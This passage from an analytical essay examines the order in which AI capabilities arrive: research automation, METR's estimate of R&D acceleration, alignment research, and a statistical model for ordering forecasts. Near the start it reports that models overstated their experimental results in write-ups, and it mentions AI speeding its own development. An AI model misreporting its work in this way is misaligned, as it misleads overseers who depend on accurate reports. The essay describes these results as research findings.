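Models have had much weaker results in AI research. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of the ability to invent one.

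Epoch AI's task had a numerical score, so the failure can't be due to the lack of a clear target. But training experiments are slow and expensive, whereas a proof checker gives an answer almost at once. One would expect this difference from mathematics if the speed and cost of checking matter as well as its reliability.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues also removed the numerical target. They used a *shadow evaluation*, in which an AI agent gets the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade its attempt. The agent can't look up the answer because it isn't online or in the training data. The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when new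 data differs from what a model for tabular data was built to handle.

Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each paper, with $3,000 for its own running costs and further money for experiments. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. The authors nonetheless gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

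The agents began with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their running budget unspent. They asked for AI reviews of their drafts, and the internal reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same failures.

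Before the experiments, twelve of the study's coauthors predicted the results. Their median estimate of the chance of at least a "weak accept" was 30%, and ten of the twelve expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. Their predictions about engineering, the part of research that is easiest to check, were much less accurate and underestimated the agents. Nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix, but the agents solved every technical problem except one bug in the surrounding software.

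Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written both. They might also have preferred their own approaches. But their criticisms included that a conclusion didn't follow from the experiments and that the writing was too dense to understand, which are hard to explain by personal preference.

The reviews suggest that AI could improve quickly if it can recognise bad research better than it can avoid producing it, because developers could use its judgments as a training signal. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so they can't tell whether the AI reviewer was perceptive or would have rejected anything. METR also found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is a reason to doubt their judgment.

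In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a public goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company met this goal. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged the results. OpenAI's next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028, so it expects the step from assigned tasks to supervised research to take about 18 months.

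### Research on alignment

OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. If so, progress on safety could keep up with progress on capabilities. The danger is that AI becomes able to make models more capable well before it can make them safer.

AI can already do some alignment research when the goal is to improve a score. In a 2026 experiment listed by Kirgis and colleagues, Wen and colleagues had several AI agents work in parallel to improve weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. This setup stands in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. Wen and colleagues report that the agents outperformed a limited human effort.

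The personas question in the shadow evaluations came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and is close to alignment. The agent's paper was a failure, but it scored slightly higher than the one on tables and contained a result that interested its reviewers. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent found that training on the style of such answers alone did not have this effect.

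METR's task of designing new AI evaluations is also safety research, and AI produced nothing useful on it. But that task has a different subject from weak-to-strong training and, unlike it, has no score. These results therefore don't show that AI is worse at alignment research than at other AI research when both are equally easy to check. A fair test would give the same agents matched questions from each field, with equally clear measures of success.

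Alignment research as a whole could still fall behind capability research, because more of it may be hard to check. A developer can measure within days whether a new training method improves a model's programming. It is much harder to score whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tested, and a method that only teaches the model to pass the tests could look like a success. If AI first speeds up work whose results are easy to score, it will speed up capability research more, even if it is equally skilled at both.

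### Faster AI development before independent research

The last step of the assumed sequence is AI speeding up its own development. METR investigated this at Anthropic, with access to internal information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck to further acceleration.

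If progress doubled and AI accounts for just over half of the increase, AI raised the pace by just over 50%. *AI 2027* gave about the same speed-up for early 2026, but only for algorithmic progress. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be closer to 15%.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

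A small METR experiment gives more direct evidence that newer models help researchers more. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave people eight hours to make a program for adapting AI models run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The gain may be smaller on work that depends on judgment, because the result of this task was easy to measure.

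In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen steadily. FutureSearch notes that the safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists Google's danger thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. But The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains in an interview published on 29 November.

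The October report and Kavukcuoglu's remark can both be true. AI would be a major factor in progress, even at an unchanged pace, if it made up for other sources of progress becoming harder to exploit. It may also be that more changed in the second half of autumn than the October data could show, or that Kavukcuoglu was less careful in an interview than the company was in its report.

According to METR's findings, the last two steps of the assumed sequence came in the opposite order at Anthropic. Development sped up, apparently because of AI, while tests from the same months suggested that AI could not yet do open-ended research alone. This is possible because researchers can delegate programming, experiments and monitoring to AI and still make the decisions themselves. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than steady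 improvement on well-defined measures. If it depends little on open-ended research, AI could speed up development much more without first learning to choose good research questions.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers whether the acceleration will feed on itself. He divides the loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's findings made him much more confident in the first stage. He thinks a doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would almost immediately stop AI labour from helping, but that the shortage could still matter later. So he now expects AI research to be fully automated sooner, but has only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that progress will then become explosive.

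### How the predicted orders have held up

| Predicted order | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Programming and experiments before research judgment | Held |
| Long, well-specified tasks before open-ended AI research | Held |
| Independent AI research before faster AI development | Reversed at Anthropic, if METR's estimate is right |
| Long tasks before research mathematics | Depends on the threshold |
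| Capability research before alignment research | Not yet clear |

Whether autonomy on long tasks came before research mathematics depends on the threshold for autonomy. Leading journals had accepted proofs from Axiom's system by May 2026. Autonomy came first if it means doing a day's work half the time, since Opus 4.6 had reached a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February. Mathematics came first if the threshold is a week's work half the time, because METR's reported figures reached that level only with GPT-6 Astra. Mathematics also came first if autonomy requires 80% success on a day's work, since the best measured 80% horizon in May was about three hours.

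There is also a much higher threshold for faster development than the one Anthropic may have passed. Planned Obsolescence defined near-full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow its progress by less than 25%. In January, Cotra thought that dismissing them would almost halt progress. By that definition, the original order could still hold, because a company could hardly manage without its researchers until AI could choose research questions and recognise dead ends.

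## Estimating which capability comes first

A team that can build only one safeguard at a time needs to know which danger is more likely to come first, and how much more likely. Forecasters usually give a separate date for each capability, and the team can't judge from those dates alone how confident to be about the order. A simple model combines the dates with a record of past errors to estimate the odds that one capability will arrive before another.

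### The shared-pace model

Let T be the time until a capability arrives. The model splits its logarithm into three parts:

ln T = m + s + e

Here m is the log of the forecaster's median wait, s is the error in the shared pace, which is the same for every capability, and e is a separate error for each capability. The separate errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Using logs measures errors as ratios, so forecasting two years for a wait that lasts four is as large an error as forecasting ten years for one that lasts twenty.

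If AI progresses more slowly than expected overall, s lengthens both waits by the same factor, so it cancels when we compare capabilities A and B:

ln T_B − ln T_A = (m_B − m_A) + (e_B − e_A)

The difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of σ√2, so

P(A before B) = Φ((m_B − m_A) / (σ√2))

where Φ is the normal distribution function, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%.

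Suppose the median waits are two years for A and four for B. Their logs differ by ln 2, or 0.69. If σ is 0.3, the formula gives Φ(1.63), a 95% chance that A comes first. If σ is 0.8, it gives Φ(0.61), or 73%. For a given σ, only the ratio of the medians matters, so medians of ten and twenty years give the same probability.

| Median waits for A and B | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
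| 2 and 2.5 years | 70% | 62% | 58% |
| 2 and 3 years | 83% | 72% | 64% |
| 2 and 4 years | 95% | 84% | 73% |
| 2 and 8 years | Over 99% | 98% | 89% |

A forecaster can be very unsure of the dates and still be confident about the order. Suppose the shared error s has a standard deviation of 0.7 and σ is 0.3. The total error for A then has a standard deviation of √(0.49 + 0.09), or 0.76, and the 90% range for A's arrival runs from about seven months to seven years. The chance that A comes before B is still 95%. If none of that error were shared, σ would be 0.76 and the chance would be only 74%.

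### Estimating σ from past forecasts

The 13 dated tasks in the 2016 survey of AI researchers give a rough value for σ. AI matched the best Putnam entrants after nine years instead of the predicted 35, a log error of ln(9/35), or −1.36. It answered factoid questions after six years instead of five, an error of +0.18. The 13 errors average −0.46, so a typical task took about 63% of the predicted time. That average is the survey's error in the shared pace. The standard deviation around it, 0.56, is an estimate of σ. With that value, a capability with a two-year median has an 81% chance of arriving before one with a four-year median.

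Two tasks have a large effect on this estimate. Without the Putnam and top theorems tasks, σ falls to 0.36 and the chance rises to 91%. Both percentages are probably too high because the calculation leaves out the 19 tasks without dates. Some of those, such as laundry and Angry Birds, were already overdue in early 2023.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, built a much larger record for the costs of 53 technologies. They extended each cost trend from many past dates, using only the data available by then, and measured the errors in more than 6,000 forecasts. They used errors like these to estimate the chance that solar panels would become cheaper than an imaginary rival that cost a third as much in 2013. Solar panels had been getting about 10% cheaper each year, and Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance that they would cost at least as much in 2030 as in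 2013. If the rival's price never changed, those figures imply a chance of about 72% that solar would be cheaper by 2030.

Farmer and Lafond's formula for comparing two technologies also uses the normal distribution and assumes independent errors. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had used similar reasoning in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) to model how people decide which of two things, such as handwriting samples, is better. The technologies Farmer and Lafond studied already existed and had prices to measure, but forecasts of AI capabilities also have to allow for some that never arrive.

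### Where the model fails

The shared-pace model is illustrative, and its most serious fault is the assumption that every capability eventually arrives. About 30% of the topics in the first five Japanese surveys had not arrived, even in part, by around 2009. Suppose A and B each have an independent 30% chance of never arriving. With σ at 0.3, the chance that A comes first falls from 95% to 67%. The chance that B comes first is 24%, and the chance that neither arrives is 9%. In this example, allowing for the chance that a capability never arrives lowers A's chance of coming first more than raising σ to 0.8 does.

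The forecast errors for similar skills may also be correlated. A better way to train models on code, for example, could bring forward both hacking and software engineering. If the correlation between the two errors is ρ, the formula divides by σ√(2(1 − ρ)) instead of σ√2. When σ is 0.8, a correlation of 0.5 raises A's chance of coming first from 73% to 81%. The correlation could be negative if developers move researchers and computing power from one skill to the other. At −0.5, A's chance falls to 69%.

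The model also assumes that each separate error averages zero, but forecasters may misjudge a domain in the same direction every time. The researchers surveyed in 2016 and Ajeya Cotra in January 2026 both expected mathematics to come later in the order than it did. If B is a mathematical milestone and forecasters have again made its wait twice as long as it should be relative to other fields, its corrected median is two years, the same as A's, and A and B are equally likely to come first.

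Finally, the formula compares only two named capabilities. If three rivals each have a median of four years and σ is 0.3, A has a 95% chance of coming before any given one of them but only about an 88% chance of coming before all three. Unlisted capabilities further reduce A's chance of coming first, by an amount that can't be estimated from past errors on listed ones.

### How much of AI progress is shared

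If AI's abilities tend to improve together, forecasts of different abilities are more likely to be wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI combines results from 39 benchmarks into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to these results. This method finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for most of the variation. The first sum accounted for about half of it, and every benchmark counted positively towards that sum, so a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.

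Studies from 2026 found an even stronger general factor in other sets of scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues) analysed more than 4,000 models on an open leaderboard and favoured a description with one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. It also found that larger size didn't help uniformly, since progress on one benchmark could go with worse results on another.

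A strong general factor doesn't prove that forecasting errors are shared. Suppose mathematics scores rise twice as fast as predicted and vision scores half as fast. Newer models still do better than older ones on both, so the scores are strongly correlated, even though the mathematics forecast was too low and the vision forecast too high.

Removing the effect of release date partly solves this, because it tests whether a model that is unusually good at one thing for its date is also unusually good at others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) did this for 96 versions of recent models on 12 benchmarks. The general factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks had in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the sample was too small to be sure that the adjustment lowered it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found a fall from 90% to 77% for 19 models on five benchmarks.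 Without adjusting for date, it also found that the general factor was weaker among the newest models, at 64%, than at its peak of 92% in 2023 and early 2024. But the newest group had only four models, too few to show that abilities are becoming less correlated.

Even after this adjustment, the comparison is mostly between larger and smaller models. Forecasters usually want to know when the best available model will reach a threshold, so changes in how fast the best models improve are better evidence. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the top score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizon about 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in both measures and in a mathematics index, but none in WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit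 working code without outside tools.

Extending the earlier trends would therefore have predicted waits about 1.9 times too long for the general index, 1.4 times too long for the time horizon and roughly right for WeirdML. The logs of those three factors have a standard deviation of about 0.3, compared with 0.56 from the 2016 survey. But this is a very small sample, and all three measures depend heavily on programming or mathematics, so their errors should be more alike than those for persuasion and hacking.

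The size of each acceleration also depends on the scale used to measure it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a small step in a benchmark score can be a large step in ability, or the reverse. A 90% acceleration on one scale and a 40% acceleration on another might reflect the same change in ability. The evidence suggests that AI has a shared pace, but it doesn't give a reliable value for σ across domains.

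### Forethought's case for preparing by sequence

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that the expected sequence should guide preparation. Forethought, a research organisation, reasons that early changes from AI will affect who has power, what tools people have and how they think about AI. A plan for advanced AI could therefore fail because it assumes that the rest of the world will be much as it is today. The article describes three example paths:

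| Path | What happens first | What to prepare for |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI has modest effects until a breakthrough leads rapidly to superintelligence | Automating safety research, and perhaps a coordinated slowdown |
| Turbocharged economy | AI agents speed up many industries and kinds of research | Directing huge amounts of AI labour, and governments that can't keep up with companies |
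| Epistemics first | AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate | Ambitious coordination, and AI systems that mislead the people who rely on them |

Some people prefer to focus on human-level AI because it may matter most in the end. Forethought replies that this amounts to betting on the silent path. The bet would make sense if AI advanced too quickly for anything else to change first, or if people could do unusually useful work in that case. Forethought finds neither reason convincing, because current AI already seems close to causing important changes and technology seldom advances in large jumps. Events in 2026 mostly support Forethought's view. AI proved research-level theorems and found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software while it still couldn't do open-ended research by itself.

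Lizka, one of the article's three authors, argues in *The first type of transformative AI* that better predictions of sequence are at least as important as better predictions of dates. The article gives five factors for making them:

- technical requirements, meaning the capabilities and breakthroughs each change needs
- attention and investment, including any political or public resistance
- the time it would take to refine a technology and for people to adopt it
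- comparison, or whether one technology makes it likely that another already exists
- deliberate efforts by technologists, funders or the public to favour one path

Adoption takes time, so social changes can arrive in a different order from the capabilities that cause them. AI beat champion debaters in experiments, but nobody has shown that it has swung an election. Forethought doesn't weight the factors on its list, so two people could use the same list and predict opposite sequences. They could still use the list to choose inputs for the shared-pace model, because technical requirements and investment affect the medians, and comparison can reveal which errors are linked.

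The case for sequencing also depends on how likely the predicted order is to be right. With the σ estimated from the 2016 survey and medians of two and four years, a team that prepared only for the danger more likely to come first would be wrong about one time in five, even if both capabilities were certain to arrive. It would usually be safer to prepare for both dangers and put more effort into the likelier one.

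### When developers choose the order

One objection to all such forecasts is that AI developers partly choose the order by deciding where to invest. Epoch AI found some evidence of this in the second pattern in its benchmark data, which it called "Claudiness". Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI thinks this reflects Anthropic's focus on coding agents, though the pattern was only borderline significant.

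Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability improves everything, and developers can do little except increase it. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for work on all of them. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but developers have far more control over the order in which capabilities arrive in a contingent world.

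Epoch AI suggests telling the two apart with an unusual test that developers haven't prepared for. WeirdML comes close, because training hasn't focused on its restrictive conditions. Progress on it didn't accelerate, which is some evidence for the contingent world. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Developers had targeted the areas that did accelerate and could check results there automatically, so either investment or verifiability could explain the gains.

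The persuasion experiments also support the reply, since additional training alone made existing models much more persuasive. But no developer controls the whole order, because a competitor can still build a capability that one developer holds back.

Forethought treats this control as an opportunity. If coordination tools would make superintelligence easier to handle, funders could try to speed up those tools first. But a commenter on Lizka's post warned that an authoritarian government with early access to better strategic insight could use it to make its power permanent. A desirable order could still turn out badly if only a few people had access to the first technology.

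Developers' choices also make forecasts harder to score. Suppose someone predicts that persuasion will come before autonomy, and companies respond by not training models to persuade. If autonomy then comes first, a scorer will mark the predicted order wrong, even though the forecast worked as a warning. Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving one set of odds if companies train for both capabilities and another if they avoid training for persuasion.

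### Asking which comes first

Surveys could use paired questions to ask about order directly. Respondents would say which of two capabilities will reach its threshold first, or answer "neither by the deadline," which allows for direction errors.

Paired answers also show how much of a forecaster's expected error is shared between the two dates, which separate dates can't show. Suppose a forecaster gives medians of two years for A and four for B, with a 90% range for A of seven months to seven years, and is equally unsure about B. A 95% chance that A comes first implies that most of the expected error is shared, while a 74% chance implies that none is.

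Organisers can also check whether a person's answers about several pairs are consistent. Someone who gives an 80% chance that A precedes B and an 80% chance that B precedes C must give at least a 60% chance that A precedes C. Organisers couldn't check this for most pairs in the 2016 survey, because each person saw only four tasks.

Thresholds in forecasting questions need to stay fixed. *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, uses whatever scores Epoch AI reports at the end of the year, even if Epoch has revised its method. If the scores change meaning, the person settling the question may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous. Forecasters then have to predict that decision as well as AI progress. A better question would name a version of the test, keep a copy of it, and say who will run it. It would also test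 the ability itself rather than rely on a company's rating, which the company can drop, as OpenAI did with its rating for persuasion.

Some measures can't be used to compare how fast AI is improving in different domains. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all scaled to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They can show that a model is unusually good at mathematics, but not that AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software engineering over the long term. Asking which index will reach 170 first would therefore be a poor test of where progress is faster.

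Each capability also needs more than one measure. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compares two versions of the general index. Outside estimates put Claude Mythos on trend on Epoch AI's version, but on Anthropic's version it appeared to represent about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version gives more weight to coding and agents. A forecast about "general capability" could therefore be right on one version and wrong on the other.

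The table gives invented thresholds for the capabilities that matter most for alignment, with 2026 results for comparison.

| Capability | Possible threshold | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | One conversation moves opinion by 5 points out of 100, measured six months later | 1.9 points after ten months |
| Persuasion | One conversation increases a new charitable donation four months later | No detectable effect |
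| Autonomy | An 80% time horizon of 40 hours on a fixed set of tasks | About 3 hours in May |
| Autonomy | Agents complete 80% of a fixed set of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone | 46% of such tasks at OpenAI |
| Research skill | Authors give at least a "weak accept" to AI's version of their unpublished paper in 10 of 20 trials | Neither of two papers |
| Research skill | AI invents a training method as good as an unseen human one | 15% of the human method's gain |

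With three capabilities and two measures for each, there are four comparisons for every pair, or 12 in total. If autonomy comes before persuasion in all four, the order doesn't depend on one choice of test. If the comparisons disagree, the order depends on what people mean by persuasion, as it did with Sam Altman's forecast.

The two capabilities in a question should also be clearly different. If both tests mostly measure the same general factor, the one with the lower threshold will usually come first, so the answer depends mostly on how the organisers set the thresholds. Zhu proposes two checks for new benchmarks that would help here. The first is whether the benchmark is still distinct from the others after adjusting for release date, and the second is whether several factors predict its scores better than a single average does. Zhu found that benchmarks of professional work failed the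 first check but passed the second, although the second result reversed with a different kind of statistical model.

Organisers would need many pairs to measure forecasters' skill. If forecasters are right about 67% of the time, roughly their success rate in the 2016 survey, organisers would need about 65 unrelated pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing them from people who guess. Pairs that share a milestone count for less, because one surprise can affect several answers. Most pairs should also have medians close together, so that the answers aren't obvious.

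The tests for both capabilities should run on the same schedule. If one team measures time horizons every month and another measures lasting persuasion once a year, the autonomy threshold will go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, and the persuasion threshold for about six months. If AI reaches the two thresholds only a few months apart, this difference alone could reverse the recorded order.
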